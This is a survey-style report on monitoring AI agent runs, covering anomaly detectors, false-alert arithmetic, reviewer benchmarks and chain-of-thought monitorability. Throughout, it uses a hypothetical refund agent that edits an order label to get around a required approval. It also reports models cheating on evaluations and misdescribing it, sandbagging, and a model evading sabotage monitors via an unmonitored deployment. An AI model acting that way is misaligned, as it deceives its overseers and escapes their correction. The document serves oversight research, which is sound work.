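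The ranking depends partly on the weights. Rules about the order and number of calls made up about 73% of the total weight, so a model that worked in an unusual order lost many points even if its answer was correct. The tools only did integer arithmetic, so a step out of order didn't have the kind of consequences that a skipped approval would. Elkoussy and Perez could also generate their rules automatically from a correct run, while a company would need experts to write them. The researchers did not study what happens when those experts make mistakes.

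### Other measures of departure

If the shop has a recording of one good run, it can count the edits needed to turn a new run into that one. Elkoussy and Perez use such a measure as part of the reward when they train a model. Inserting, deleting or replacing a step adds 1 to the distance, and calling the right tool with different arguments adds 0.5. The harmful run, with the changed label, is at distance 1 because it has a label edit where the approval should be. The harmless run needs one deletion and one insertion, which puts it at distance 2, further from the good run than the harmful one is.

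Anomaly detection compares a run with past runs. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) built a map from each of twelve public collections of agent runs, showing which step can follow which. It defined fitness more simply than the alignment formula does, as the share of a run's steps that the map can replay. This fitness was no better than guessing at separating failed runs from successful ones. Its AUROC, the probability that a measure ranks a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, was about 0.50. This is probably because the maps include past failures, so a new failure follows routes already on the map.

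Measuring how unusual each step was proved more informative. The surprise of a step, in bits, is −log₂ of its probability given the step before. If the refund agent follows a policy check with a label edit once in 5,000 runs, the edit has a surprise of about 12 bits, compared with 1 bit if it does so in half of its runs. A classifier that used surprise and other features of the runs, such as error rates, reached an AUROC of 0.941 on simulated telecom customer service and 0.799 on coding tasks. However, the classifier was trained on runs with known outcomes, which the shop would first have to supply. In most of these collections, it predicted whether the agent would fail at its task, but the refund agent succeeded at its task. On the one collection with safety labels, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.894.

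Averaging over a whole run can hide one odd step, as it can in AgentSpy's similarity score. In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) first converted each step into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and averaged the embeddings of each run. The best detector using these averages had an F1 score of 0.69. F1 combines recall (the share of problematic runs that are flagged) with precision (the share of flagged runs that are problematic). A model that processed the steps in order scored 0.88 to 0.94, but did worse on runs of more than ten steps (0.87) than on runs of two to five (0.96).

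Even a correct alert may leave the reviewer with a lot to read. In *TrajAD*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 63,484 runs, half of them containing an error that a language model had inserted into a good run. A small model trained on this set detected anomalies with 82.9% precision and 82.5% recall. It found the exact step and described the error acceptably in 53.75% of cases, while untrained models did so in fewer than 10%. Liu and colleagues tested only on artificial errors, and Advani's F1 scores also come from artificial errors. These may be easier or harder to spot than the errors agents make by themselves. Advani also tested the detector on 3,986 faulty runs from two outside collections, and it flagged 86% of one and 92% of the other. Neither collection included good runs, so this test could not measure false alarms.

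A language model can also judge a run directly against a written rule. For example, *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests such judges on whether software agents kept to written requirements. These judges are flexible because they can read free text. But Bühler and colleagues, who built the AgentSpy recorder, point out that a judge may give different verdicts on the same run, and that hostile text in a tool's output can mislead it.

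A language model judge and a formal rule can also disagree on seemingly the same question. Elkoussy and Perez checked an agent's answers in two ways. The rule required every name, file path and number in an answer to appear in something the agent's tools had returned, while the judge assessed whether the run supported every claim. The two agreed on 77.6% of answers, but most answers failed both tests, so chance alone would produce nearly as much agreement. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.09. The judge accepted 6.4% of answers and the rule 20.9%. Elkoussy and Perez conclude that the judge applied the rule and added further requirements, but this doesn't fit their percentages, which imply that over half of the answers the judge accepted had failed the rule.

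### Turning reasoning into comparable steps

All of these methods except the language-model judge work best when the same step has the same name in every run. Tool calls meet this condition, but reasoning does not, because two agents can consider the same rule in different words, in a different order, or at very different lengths.

Cho and colleagues name a step after the tool it calls. If a message contains no tool call or recognisable command, they record only its author and content type. Paragraphs about avoiding an approval and about postage can therefore be recorded as the same step. Vu and colleagues keep the text of the reasoning but treat everything within one call to the model as a single event. They leave conformance checking of the reasoning to future work and warn that extracting smaller steps from it could add noise.

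The shop could have a language model label each passage of reasoning, but it would have to decide how detailed the labels should be. If the only label is "considers the policy", the refund run looks like every other run. If the labels are very detailed, almost every run is unique and looks like a departure. The choice of label can also determine the verdict before the comparison starts. The sentence about the dented box could be labeled "corrects the record" or "avoids the approval", and only the second would show a violation. The shop also has no standard reasoning procedure to compare the labels with.

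Grouping similar texts means labels don't have to be chosen in advance. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026) converts agents' outputs into embeddings, groups them by similarity, and has a language model name each group after reading a sample. In an access-control example, one group contained 58 answers that followed a particular rule for granting access, another contained 37 apologies and refusals, and three answers each formed their own group. The user treated those three as negligible, which may be sensible for improving an agent's usual behaviour, but a reviewer looking for rare violations should probably read them first.

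### When every step is acceptable

A reviewer who examined the refund run one step at a time could accept every step. The agent should check the policy, it may correct an order record, and the policy allows a refund without approval for a damaged item. The steps are wrong in combination because the agent created the condition that it then relied on.

Some steps in Advani's test runs make sense in isolation but not in the task, and some in Liu and colleagues' are "locally plausible but globally inefficient". The maps that Cho and colleagues built are weak at detecting such steps because they use only the previous step. If the refund agent rereads the order after editing it, each pair of neighbouring steps may be common in past runs, so the maps may not flag the reread. Using the previous two steps lowered the average AUROC by 0.021.

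A rule about the whole run would catch the problem by requiring approval for a refund if the agent has changed the order's label earlier in the run. Temporal logic can express this rule, but someone has to think of it first. The rule would also miss an agent that changed the label in one run and issued the refund in the next. Alignments have the same limitation. *In System Alignments we Trust!* (2025) observes that several leading techniques examine each case separately and so miss deviations that depend on how cases interact.

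### How rare problems produce false alerts

A monitor's usefulness depends heavily on how common the problem is. In one collection of coding runs that Cho and colleagues used, 84.3% failed. Their monitor raised its alert on average about a third of the way through a run, with 85.9% precision and 95.5% recall. Its F1 was 0.904, slightly below the 0.914 that flagging every run would have scored.

The shop has the opposite problem, since most of its runs are presumably fine. Suppose 100 of its 1,000,000 runs are problematic, and its monitor flags 90% of those (its recall) and 1% of the harmless runs (its false-positive rate). These rates are assumptions, and real monitors vary widely in benchmark tests. The monitor flags 90 problematic runs and 9,999 harmless ones. Its precision is therefore 90/10,089, or about 0.9%, so a reviewer would open more than 100 flagged runs for each real problem.

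In general, with recall *r*, false-positive rate *f* and a share *π* of problematic runs,

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π)).

When problems are this rare, precision depends mainly on the false-positive rate. Even perfect recall would barely improve precision. For half of the alerts to be genuine, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%, or one false alert per 11,000 harmless runs.

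Tests on balanced sets hide this. Across Advani's two artificial test sets, the detector had 94% precision and 91% recall, which implies that it flagged about 5% of the good runs. At that rate, the shop's million runs would produce nearly 50,000 false alerts and 91 correct ones. Checking each step separately can produce even more false alerts. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, independently of each other, a harmless run of 50 steps has a 39% chance of at least one false alert.

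A second monitor can examine the runs that the first one flags. If it has 95% recall and a 2% false-positive rate, and a person needs 20 minutes per case, the workload shrinks as follows:

| Runs left for a person | Problematic | Harmless | Hours of reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor | 100 | 999,900 | 333,333 |
| After the first monitor | 90 | 9,999 | 3,363 |
| After the second monitor | about 86 | about 200 | about 95 |

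The second monitor catches four or five fewer real problems but saves almost 3,300 hours of review. About 30% of the remaining cases are real problems. One person could read them in under three weeks. This assumes she reads the last case as carefully as the first, which is doubtful because reviewers tire.

This calculation assumes that the second monitor is no more likely to flag a harmless run if the first has flagged it. That is unlikely if both are language models reading the same text, because whatever makes one flag a harmless run will often make the other flag it too. If the second monitor wrongly flags 30% of the harmless runs it receives, about 3,000 false alerts remain, and reading takes 1,028 hours. In the worst case, it removes none of the false alerts, because a monitor that flags 2% of all harmless runs flags about 20,000, and these could include all 9,999 that the first one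 flagged.

The shop should therefore measure the second monitor's false-positive rate on runs the first has flagged, not on ordinary runs. It could also give the second monitor different evidence, such as the history of the order database, so the two are less likely to make the same mistake.

The second monitor never receives the ten problematic runs that the first one missed, so it can't catch them even if its errors are independent. The shop could instead run both monitors on every run and read any run that either flags. With independent errors, this would catch 99 or 100 of the problems but also produce nearly 30,000 false alerts. If the monitors shared blind spots, so that the first missed every problem the second missed, the pair would catch only 95.

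### Sampling the runs that no monitor flagged

To find out what the monitors miss, someone has to read a random sample of the runs they did not flag. If a problem occurs in a share *p* of these runs, the chance that *n* runs include no example of it is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/p. For a 95% chance of seeing a problem that affects one run in 1,000, the shop must read about 3,000 runs, which takes 1,000 hours at 20 minutes each. This assumes that the reader always recognises the problem. If she notices it only half the time, she needs to read twice as many runs.

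AgentSpy's prohibitions raised no false alarms in 32 runs without a successful attack, but the test was small. By the same rule, the result is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to roughly 9% (3/32). A 9% rate would produce about 90,000 false alerts in a million harmless runs.

Sampling works well for problems that are common but invisible to the monitors. If the refund agent changes labels in one of every 200 unflagged refunds, reading 600 of them will probably reveal it. Sampling is impractical for finding the last few rare cases. After the first monitor in the example, ten problematic runs remain among 989,911 unflagged ones, and the shop would have to read about 297,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one. If it read 3,000 and found nothing, it could reasonably conclude that fewer than one unflagged run in 1,000 was problematic, but that would still allow for almost 990 problematic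 runs, about ten times as many as the example contains.

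## Benchmark tests of automated reviewers

The shop can only estimate how many problems its monitors miss. In a benchmark, the designers know which runs contain a problem, and often where it is, so researchers can count a monitor's hits and misses and compare several monitors on the same runs.

### Monitors that read the reasoning

OpenAI published a suite of tests for automated reviewers in December 2025, and most of its datasets have been public since April 2026. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines monitorability as whether a monitor can predict some property of an agent's behaviour, here from its chain of thought. This differs from faithfulness, which is the degree to which the reasoning states what produced the answer. If a model does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4, its reasoning is incomplete, but a monitor that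 can fill in that step can still follow it.

The suite contains three types of test. Intervention tests change the model's input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. Process tests check whether the monitor can find the steps of a valid solution. Outcome-property tests check whether it can recognise a property of the result. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) gives the example of a model that cheats on a coding task with no honest solution.

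In each test, the monitor can see only the reasoning, only the actions, or all messages. OpenAI compared these views and found that monitors do far better with the reasoning than without it. OpenAI also found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor, as *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) notes.

OpenAI scores monitors with g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the product of two rates:

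g-mean² = recall × (1 − false-positive rate).

A monitor that flags everything has a g-mean² of 0 despite its perfect recall, and a monitor that flags nothing also scores 0. The shop's first monitor, with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, would score 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.89. If its false-positive rate rose to 10%, the score would only fall to 0.81, but a million runs would produce about 100,000 false alerts instead of 10,000. A monitor with a good g-mean² may therefore still produce more alerts than people can handle.

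Intervention tests need a correction, because the model might have given the same answer without the hint. Suppose it gives the hinted answer in 20% of attempts without the hint and in 80% with it. The hint accounts for at least (80 − 20)/80 = 75% of the hinted answers. If the monitor attributes 60% of those answers to the hint, *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives the monitor a score of 0.60/0.75 = 0.8. OpenAI's version of g-mean² also uses the (80 − 20)/80 ratio.

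This correction can go wrong when the hint has little effect. Guan and colleagues compare 30 attempts with the hint and 30 without, and even a useless hint appears to have a positive effect about half the time. In one training run, monitorability seemed to fall on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly. The model had mostly stopped sandbagging, so the monitor was being marked down for missing something that wasn't there, but the drop could have been mistaken for a model learning to hide its intentions. The researchers now use 60% of the attempts to decide whether an effect is real and the rest to calculate the score. With this method, too few problems remained late in training to report a score.

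### Finding the step that went wrong

After a monitor flags a run, someone still has to find the problem. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests whether a model can name the agent and the step responsible for a failure. Experts labelled failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The best automated method named the right agent in 53.5% of cases but the right step in only 14.2%, according to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

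Results have improved since then. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) puts the best published step accuracy at 52% for the benchmark's automatically generated systems and 28% for its hand-built ones. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 69% and 33% for Claude Opus 4.6, and 55% and 22% for GPT-5.4, but it also counts answers up to three steps before the labelled step as correct, so its figures are not comparable with the 14.2%.

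TRAIL, also from 2025, tests whether a reviewer can find all the errors in a run. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) explains that TRAIL's strictest measure counts a predicted error only if both its location and its category are right. Naagarajan and Streif found that 81% of 143 TRAIL runs contain more than one labelled error, with an average of four, so naming a single step where a run went wrong often means choosing between errors.

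Newer tests of this kind are still difficult. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), GPT-5.4 found the first error in 14.9% of 1,000 runs by research agents, including 21.5% of the easier runs and 5% of the harder ones. *CodeTracer* (2026) reports that three models from 2025 had F1 scores of 46–48% at locating the steps relevant to a failure in coding runs.

A method can score high on some benchmarks without reading the runs. Naagarajan and Streif found that always naming the last step was right 67–96% of the time on three sets of failed runs from τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark. Most of these agents had given up, and the label marked the point where they did. When the researchers replayed 596 failures, they could confirm in only 66 (11.1%) that a particular step had put the goal out of reach. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule based on position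 alone. By that standard, the 52% on Who&When shows skill, since always naming the first step scores 16%. The best original result on the hand-built systems, 8.8%, was worse than always naming the last step, which scores 12%.

Naagarajan and Streif also tested whether monitors could detect failed runs. A language model judge, Mistral-24B, called 99% of runs failures, and its confidence scores separated failed runs from successful ones no better than chance. A detector that measured how far the agent's internal numerical states were from those in successful runs reached an AUROC of 0.787, compared with 0.640 for transcript length. The agent and the judge were both fairly weak by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about today's best monitors.

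### Decisions that a user should check

A benchmark of failed runs would not include the refund run, because that run did not fail. Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench for software engineering. It tests whether a monitor can find decisions the user should check, and it has three sets of 100 cases.

The researchers built SpecGAP from detailed task documents and working programs that followed them, then deleted 484 requirements from the documents. The monitor has to find the choices in each program that the shortened document no longer specifies, such as how to score unanswered questions.

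SilentSwap keeps the document complete and changes five behaviours in each program. In one example, the program scores answers by similarity of meaning when the document requires an exact match. The program's existing tests pass before and after each change, but a test written for the change passes before it and fails after it, which proves that the behaviour is different. SilentSwap is the closest of the three to the refund case, where the usual check also finds nothing wrong.

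FeedbackTrace uses real sessions in which a user later objected to a coding agent's decision. The monitor receives the session up to the objection and has to identify the decision, its effect and what the user should confirm. In one session, the agent's clean-up step might have deleted data that the user wanted to keep.

Sun and colleagues also developed the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph, which organises the record before the monitor reads it. Ordinary software builds the graph without calling a language model. It divides the record into pieces of evidence, such as a tool call with its result, and links each piece to its source. It then combines pieces from the same activity into a "behaviour", which consists of the user's demand and the agent's action and response in a session, or a condition, an operation and a result in a program. The software then groups related behaviours into "scopes"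 and draws arrows between scopes where there is evidence of a connection.

The monitor receives part of this graph. For a session, it receives the behaviours in order, grouped by task, with the current task marked. For a program, it first chooses which files to inspect. The software finds the scopes in those files that match the task document, adds their immediate neighbours, and shows them with the relevant passages and code. The monitor makes the judgement itself and can check it against the originals.

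The researchers tested eight models with and without the graph. Two other models judged the answers where this required interpretation, while fixed code calculated both F1 and line-overlap scores for location and the share of evidence hits. All scores run from 0 to 1:

| Measure | What earns full marks | Average without graph | Average with graph | Best with graph |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
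| SpecGAP: missing requirements (F1) | Finds every deleted requirement and reports nothing else | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| SpecGAP: question quality | For the requirements found, asks a question that would settle the choice | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| SpecGAP: location (F1) | Points to the right file, function and lines for every requirement | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| SilentSwap: location, judged | Identifies all five places (three or four earn half) | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
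| SilentSwap: change, judged | Describes all five changes fully (four earn half) | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| SilentSwap: line overlap | Cites exactly the changed lines | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| FeedbackTrace: verification point | Names the same decision, effect and question as the reference (an incomplete match earns half) | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| FeedbackTrace: evidence support | Cites evidence that is valid, direct and sufficient (valid alone earns half) | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
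| FeedbackTrace: evidence hit | Cites at least one piece of the reference evidence | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The best monitor on real sessions, GLM-5.3 with the graph, scored only 0.52 for identifying the decision the user should verify. Every session in the set contains such a decision, so the score doesn't measure how often a monitor would flag a session that needed no attention.

The graph helped more with finding evidence than with understanding it. Line overlap on SilentSwap rose by 0.15, but the score for describing the changes rose by only 0.03. How the graph is organised seems to matter, because seven of the eight models scored lower on missing requirements with a simpler graph of the code than with no graph.

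Monitors did worse on longer records. For three of the monitors without the graph, the average evidence-hit score fell from 0.67 on the shortest third of sessions to 0.42 on the longest third. Adding the graph raised the score on the longest third by 0.11. This matters because people have the least time to read the longest runs.

The monitors might do better with more reasoning. Six of the eight ran with reasoning off, and the other two, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, ran at a low setting. One of those two had the best score, or tied for it, on eight of the nine measures. FeedbackTrace also has a gap that more reasoning can't fix, because users object only to decisions they notice. The refund customer was happy and no supervisor saw the label edit, so a case like hers would not have been included.

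### Testing a diagnosis by replay

Most failure benchmarks compare a diagnosis with a label someone assigned, but *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tests whether acting on the diagnosis would have made the failed run succeed. Its simulated company is much like the shop. Agents look up orders, read policies, issue refunds, adjust stock and send emails, and software checks whether the final state is exactly right.

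A reviewing model receives the full record of a failed run. It knows that the run failed but not why, and it must choose one step and one replacement action. The software restores the company to its state just before that step and carries out the replacement. The original agent then continues on its own, five times over. As a placebo, the agent also continues five times from the same step with its original action. The score is

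causal repair = success rate after the replacement − success rate after the original action.

In one run, the agent worked out a customer's late-delivery refunds and sent her an email that failed the check. Grok 4.7 replaced the email. The agent then succeeded in all five continuations, compared with one of five under the placebo, for a score of +80 points. Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent failed all five times with this change but succeeded three of five times without it, for a score of −60. The placebo matters because runs restarted at a random step with no correction succeeded 27.7% of the time.

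Canale and Soulis tested 13 models on 62 failures. Average causal repair ranged from +32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to +51.3 for Grok 4.7. With so few cases, no difference between models was statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. The ranking also depended on the amount of reasoning: Claude Haiku 5.5 rose to +47.4 at its maximum setting.

Individual diagnoses were less stable than the averages. When GPT-6 Luna diagnosed the same failures a second time, it chose the same step in 74% of cases, and its score on each case changed by 21 points on average. A shop should therefore at least repeat an automated diagnosis before changing its procedures because of it.

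Agreement between reviewers was also a poor guide. In 87% of cases, GPT-6 Astra chose the step that most other models favoured, more often than any other model did, but it came only eighth on causal repair. Naming the last step didn't work here either. When the researchers made GPT-6.1 Sol do this, its score fell from +45.2 to +28.1.

In the live version of the test, a supervising model sees each irreversible action before it happens and may replace one action per run. It doesn't know whether the run will fail, and the researchers mixed in 25 runs that were going to succeed. Four models took both tests on the same 62 failures:

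| Model | Causal repair after the fact | Causal repair live |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +47.1 | +45.5 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +45.2 | +30.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +37.1 | +32.9 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | +32.3 | +35.5 |

The difference was statistically significant only for GPT-6.1 Sol. When supervising live, it tended to intervene early and make the agent read a document or an order, but the agent could still make its original mistake afterward. When reviewing after the fact, it usually placed the correction where the mistake was. Good post-hoc review is therefore not enough reason to trust a model with live supervision.

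Recognising failing runs was easier than fixing them. The five live supervisors intervened in 59 to 62 of the 62 failing runs and in one to eight of the 25 sound ones. But the researchers kept only runs whose outcome hardly changed when the agent restarted, which left out the borderline cases. The company's check also covers only the final state, so a run that reached the right state by a forbidden route would count as a success. ReplayRCA therefore tests how well a model diagnoses a known failure, but not whether it would detect the refund agent's edit.

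### Reasoning with built-in markers

Reviewing could also become easier if agents wrote their reasoning differently. In *Behavior Cue Reasoning*, Cui, Killian and Ammanabrolu (2026) trained small models to write a marker and then their current best answer whenever that answer changed. To make the training examples, they cut off a model's reasoning after each step, asked for an immediate answer, and inserted that answer into the reasoning if it differed from the previous one. Two more markers show whether the model will continue or stop, and outside software can insert them to make the model do either.

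If the refund agent worked like this, its reasoning might show the planned action changing from "request approval" to "change the label", and a reviewer could go straight to that point. Some evidence suggests that such a shortened record is useful. On mathematics problems, a monitor that saw only the sequence of answers and the amount of reasoning between them learned to cut as much as half of the wasted reasoning.

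The safety results depend heavily on the monitor. In a game where an agent collects objects while avoiding hazards, the markers alone left the success rate at 46%. Adding a rule-based monitor that replaced unsafe actions with the last safe one the agent had considered raised it to 96%. A safe action had appeared earlier in more than 80% of the cases where the reasoning ended in an unsafe one. The rules could identify unsafe actions almost perfectly, but the shop has no comparable rule for deciding which edits to an order are legitimate. Language-model monitors were much less reliable, with F1 scores of at most 66% with markers and 49% without. The markers also show only what the model intends to do, so a reviewer still has to judge why.

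### Planted faults and shared blind spots

Planting faults lets researchers know the right answer for certain, but it also determines what kind of failure a monitor is tested on. Who&When Pro, a successor to Who&When, contains 12,326 failed runs. *ReCast* (2026) explains that the benchmark's designers inserted an error into each successful run and kept only the runs that failed as a result. Every run in the set therefore has one step that decided the outcome. Only about one in nine of the natural failures that Naagarajan and Streif replayed had such a step, although the share was much higher in some other settings. A monitor chosen for its score on planted errors may be good at spotting a sudden wrong action but poor at noticing that the agent left out a step, such as requesting approval.

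Simulated customers can also distort results. Naagarajan and Streif tested a detector that compared the text of each run with that of successful runs. Its AUROC fell from 0.805 to 0.547 when a different language model played the customer, so the original score depended partly on how the simulated customer wrote.

A reviewer may also miss the same errors as the agent it reviews. If the refund agent's model treats the dented box as enough reason to change the label, a monitor based on the same model may do the same.

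The evidence on whether the models share blind spots is indirect. In ReplayRCA, all 13 models failed to repair the same five of the 62 failures. That could be a shared blind spot, but Canale and Soulis point out that some failures combine several mistakes, which one replacement action can't fix. Choosing the most successful model for each failure in hindsight would have given a success rate of 72.3%, compared with 55.8% for Grok 4.7 alone. This suggests that the models often failed on different cases, although choosing in hindsight also counts lucky successes.

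Results for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash suggest that a model can catch many of its own recurring mistakes when its task is to supervise, so a blind spot shared by agent and supervisor need not be complete. The model had produced 41 of the 62 failing runs, and the researchers had selected failures that the agents tended to repeat. As a live supervisor, it intervened in all 62 and achieved a causal repair of +43.5, close to the best result.

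These mistakes were on questions with a definite right answer, such as the correct refund under a written policy. Deciding whether a dented box justifies changing a label takes judgement, and models with similar training may be more likely to agree on a bad answer to that kind of question. To test this, researchers could give the same runs to reviewers from the agent's own model family and from other families, and compare which problems each reviewer misses.

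## Experiments on whether written reasoning shows what drove the agent

Even a reviewer from another model family usually has to read what the agent wrote about its own work. In the refund run, the agent gave the dented box and the need for an accurate record as its reasons for changing the label. If it actually changed the label because the original one required approval, even a perfect reader would get the wrong explanation. Reviewing the reasoning therefore depends on how faithfully the text reflects what drove the agent.

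### Changing one input at a time

Researchers test whether a chain of thought is faithful by changing one input, checking whether the action changes, and then looking for that input in the chain of thought. If the action changes but the input never appears in the reasoning, the reasoning has left out something that affected the action. Reading a single run can't establish faithfulness, because a true explanation and an invented one can use the same words.

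To test the approval rule, the shop could run the agent 100 times on the coffee-grinder message with the rule in place, and 100 times with a policy that waives approval for everyone. Suppose the agent changes the label in 60 of the first 100 runs and in 3 of the second 100. Leaving chance variation aside, the rule accounts for at least 57 of the 60 edits. If the agent mentions approval in only 12 of the 60 chains of thought, then at least 45 edits depended on the rule without the agent mentioning it.

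The shop can answer the tracking question by running the same test on the dented box. If the agent still changes the label in 58 of 100 runs after the shop deletes the box from the message, the dent made almost no difference, even if the agent cites it whenever the message mentions it.

But the answer describes only the agent's general tendency. It doesn't show which of the 60 edits would have happened anyway, so the shop can't use it to determine the agent's motive in any one customer's case. The shop also can't test for inputs it doesn't suspect.

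Turpin and colleagues applied this design to chains of thought in 2023. In one version, they arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). The models' answers followed the pattern, but their justifications didn't include it. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They added hints to the questions and found that when a hint changed the answer, it was often missing from the reasoning.

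METR replied the same year that reasoning can be informative even when it is incomplete, especially when a model can't do the task without writing steps down. A model can follow a simple hint without writing any steps, so leaving the hint out of its reasoning is only weak evidence that it would also leave out the steps of a long calculation. This seems right, and it means hint experiments can't give a general rate of unfaithfulness. But the refund agent's edit is more like following a hint than doing a long calculation, because it takes one idea and one tool call.

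### Missing reasoning in agent runs

Agents also leave out reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran five leading models 475 times each on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated in some runs, for example by looking up answers online or probing the evaluation software. Some wrote hardly any reasoning for the step that AISI flagged. Others considered whether a step counted as cheating and then took it anyway.

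AISI doesn't think the models were trying to deceive anyone. The models choose how much to write before each action, so a gap in the reasoning isn't evidence of concealment. But a reviewer still can't see why the agent took the step, and she can't assume that the model would have written something if the step had been improper.

Asking the agent afterwards was not a reliable check either, because the models described their own wrongdoing and called it wrong less than half the time. Follow-up questions may still help if a monitor also reads the chain of thought the model writes while answering them. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's test suite, found that monitors did better when they received it. The shop could therefore ask the refund agent why it changed the label, and give a monitor both the reply and the chain of thought behind it.

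### Reasoning a model needs and reasoning it tends to write

A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces its next piece of text, so for a longer calculation it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. A reviewer can therefore expect to find at least some of those steps in its written reasoning. On easier tasks, a model may write out its reasoning only because training made that a habit, and it could do the same reasoning without writing it down. In *Loss of Oversight*, a report for AISI, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026) call monitorability "necessity-based" when it rests on the need to write.

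The distinction matters most when a reviewer finds nothing suspicious. Let *π* be the share of label edits that are improper, and *r* the chance that the reasoning behind an improper edit reveals it. If false alarms are left out of the calculation, the chance that an edit is improper after a clean reading is

π(1 − r) / (π(1 − r) + 1 − π).

Suppose one in ten of an agent's edits is improper. If the agent's written reasoning would reveal 95% of improper edits, then when a reviewer finds nothing wrong in the reasoning, the chance that the edit is improper falls from 10% to about 0.6%. If the reasoning would reveal only 30%, the chance is still about 7%, so the reviewer has learned very little.

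The label edit probably belongs with the second figure. A scheme to spread forty refunds, each below the approval limit, over several accounts might come closer to the first, because the agent would have to track names and amounts. But it could record the amounts as ordinary bookkeeping and never mention their purpose. Reasoning that the agent must write out to do a task shows the steps but may leave out the motive. A monitor that searches for incriminating remarks would then miss the scheme, but one that checks whether the calculations belong to the assigned task might catch it.

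A model could also keep reasoning in writing but steer what it writes. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, published in March 2026, measured this ability, which researchers call controllability, by giving models problems with a rule about the reasoning. For example, a model might have to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed such rules in 2.7% of its chains of thought, compared with 61.9% of its final answers. Larger models had more control. Models had less control when they reasoned for longer and after more reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards successful attempts.

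OpenAI called the low scores good news, because a model that can't avoid a word on request may also be unable to disguise a plan. The inference is indirect, since avoiding a word is different from hiding a purpose. But within six months, OpenAI's newest model no longer scored low.

### The drop in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its chain of thought and was less likely to put incriminating information there.

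OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which monitors saw only the model's reasoning, only its actions, or both, as in the company's benchmark suite. OpenAI measured each monitor's recall, first without trying to influence what the model revealed, and then while encouraging the model to evade the monitors.

Monitorability fell even without that encouragement. The monitor given both did significantly worse on Astra than on Sol at most output lengths, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, which quotes the card. Astra's chains of thought were shorter, were more often empty or nearly so, and often omitted or weakened the evidence a monitor needed.

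The tests of control and evasion gave mixed results:

| Test | What the model had to do | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controllability | Keep to a rule about how it reasons | In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, Sol 16.1% and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7% |
| Sandbagging | Perform badly on purpose without a monitor noticing | Astra evaded even monitors built to detect sandbagging |
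| Sabotage | Complete a coding task and a secret harmful task | Astra sometimes evaded OpenAI's internal monitors, for example when it started a deployment that no monitor covered |
| Hidden mathematics | Solve an unrelated mathematics problem during another task | A monitor that saw everything always noticed |

The mathematics test is the best evidence that a model still has to reveal the reasoning a task requires. OpenAI found no sign of steganography, which here would mean hiding the mathematical working in ordinary text on another subject. It concluded that the risk of evasion may largely be confined to tasks that need little reasoning. The refund agent's edit was such a task. The monitor also had a considerable advantage because it was instructed to look for irrelevant mathematics, whereas the shop doesn't know in advance what kind of side task to look for.

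AISI tested Astra before release and found that it could solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning. It also found that Astra's raw reasoning was "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret", in the words of the UK's AI minister, quoted by The Stack. AISI had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra's monitorability as an agent. Its estimate of how much mathematics Astra can do without writing out its reasoning may also be too high, because the model may have seen some of the problems in training.

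AISI also found that up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. This finding may matter more to a company that rents the model, because a company relying on summaries would then have no account of most steps, whatever the original reasoning contained.

### Why it fell and how much was lost

OpenAI said it was confident that changes to the model's architecture had not caused the drop. It added that the drop accompanies a greater ability to do tasks without writing anything first. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* cites a report in The Information that a new technique had improved the model's performance and might also have made its thinking less transparent. OpenAI disputed this and said the model's sparser reasoning was unintentional.

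In November, OpenAI gave a fuller account in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). The paper studied two stand-ins for monitorability: a model's ability to solve problems without a chain of thought, and its ability to control that chain of thought when it writes one. Models with lower perplexity (those that predict text more accurately) reasoned better without writing, as did models with certain architectural changes. Reinforcement learning and training data written by other models could increase control.

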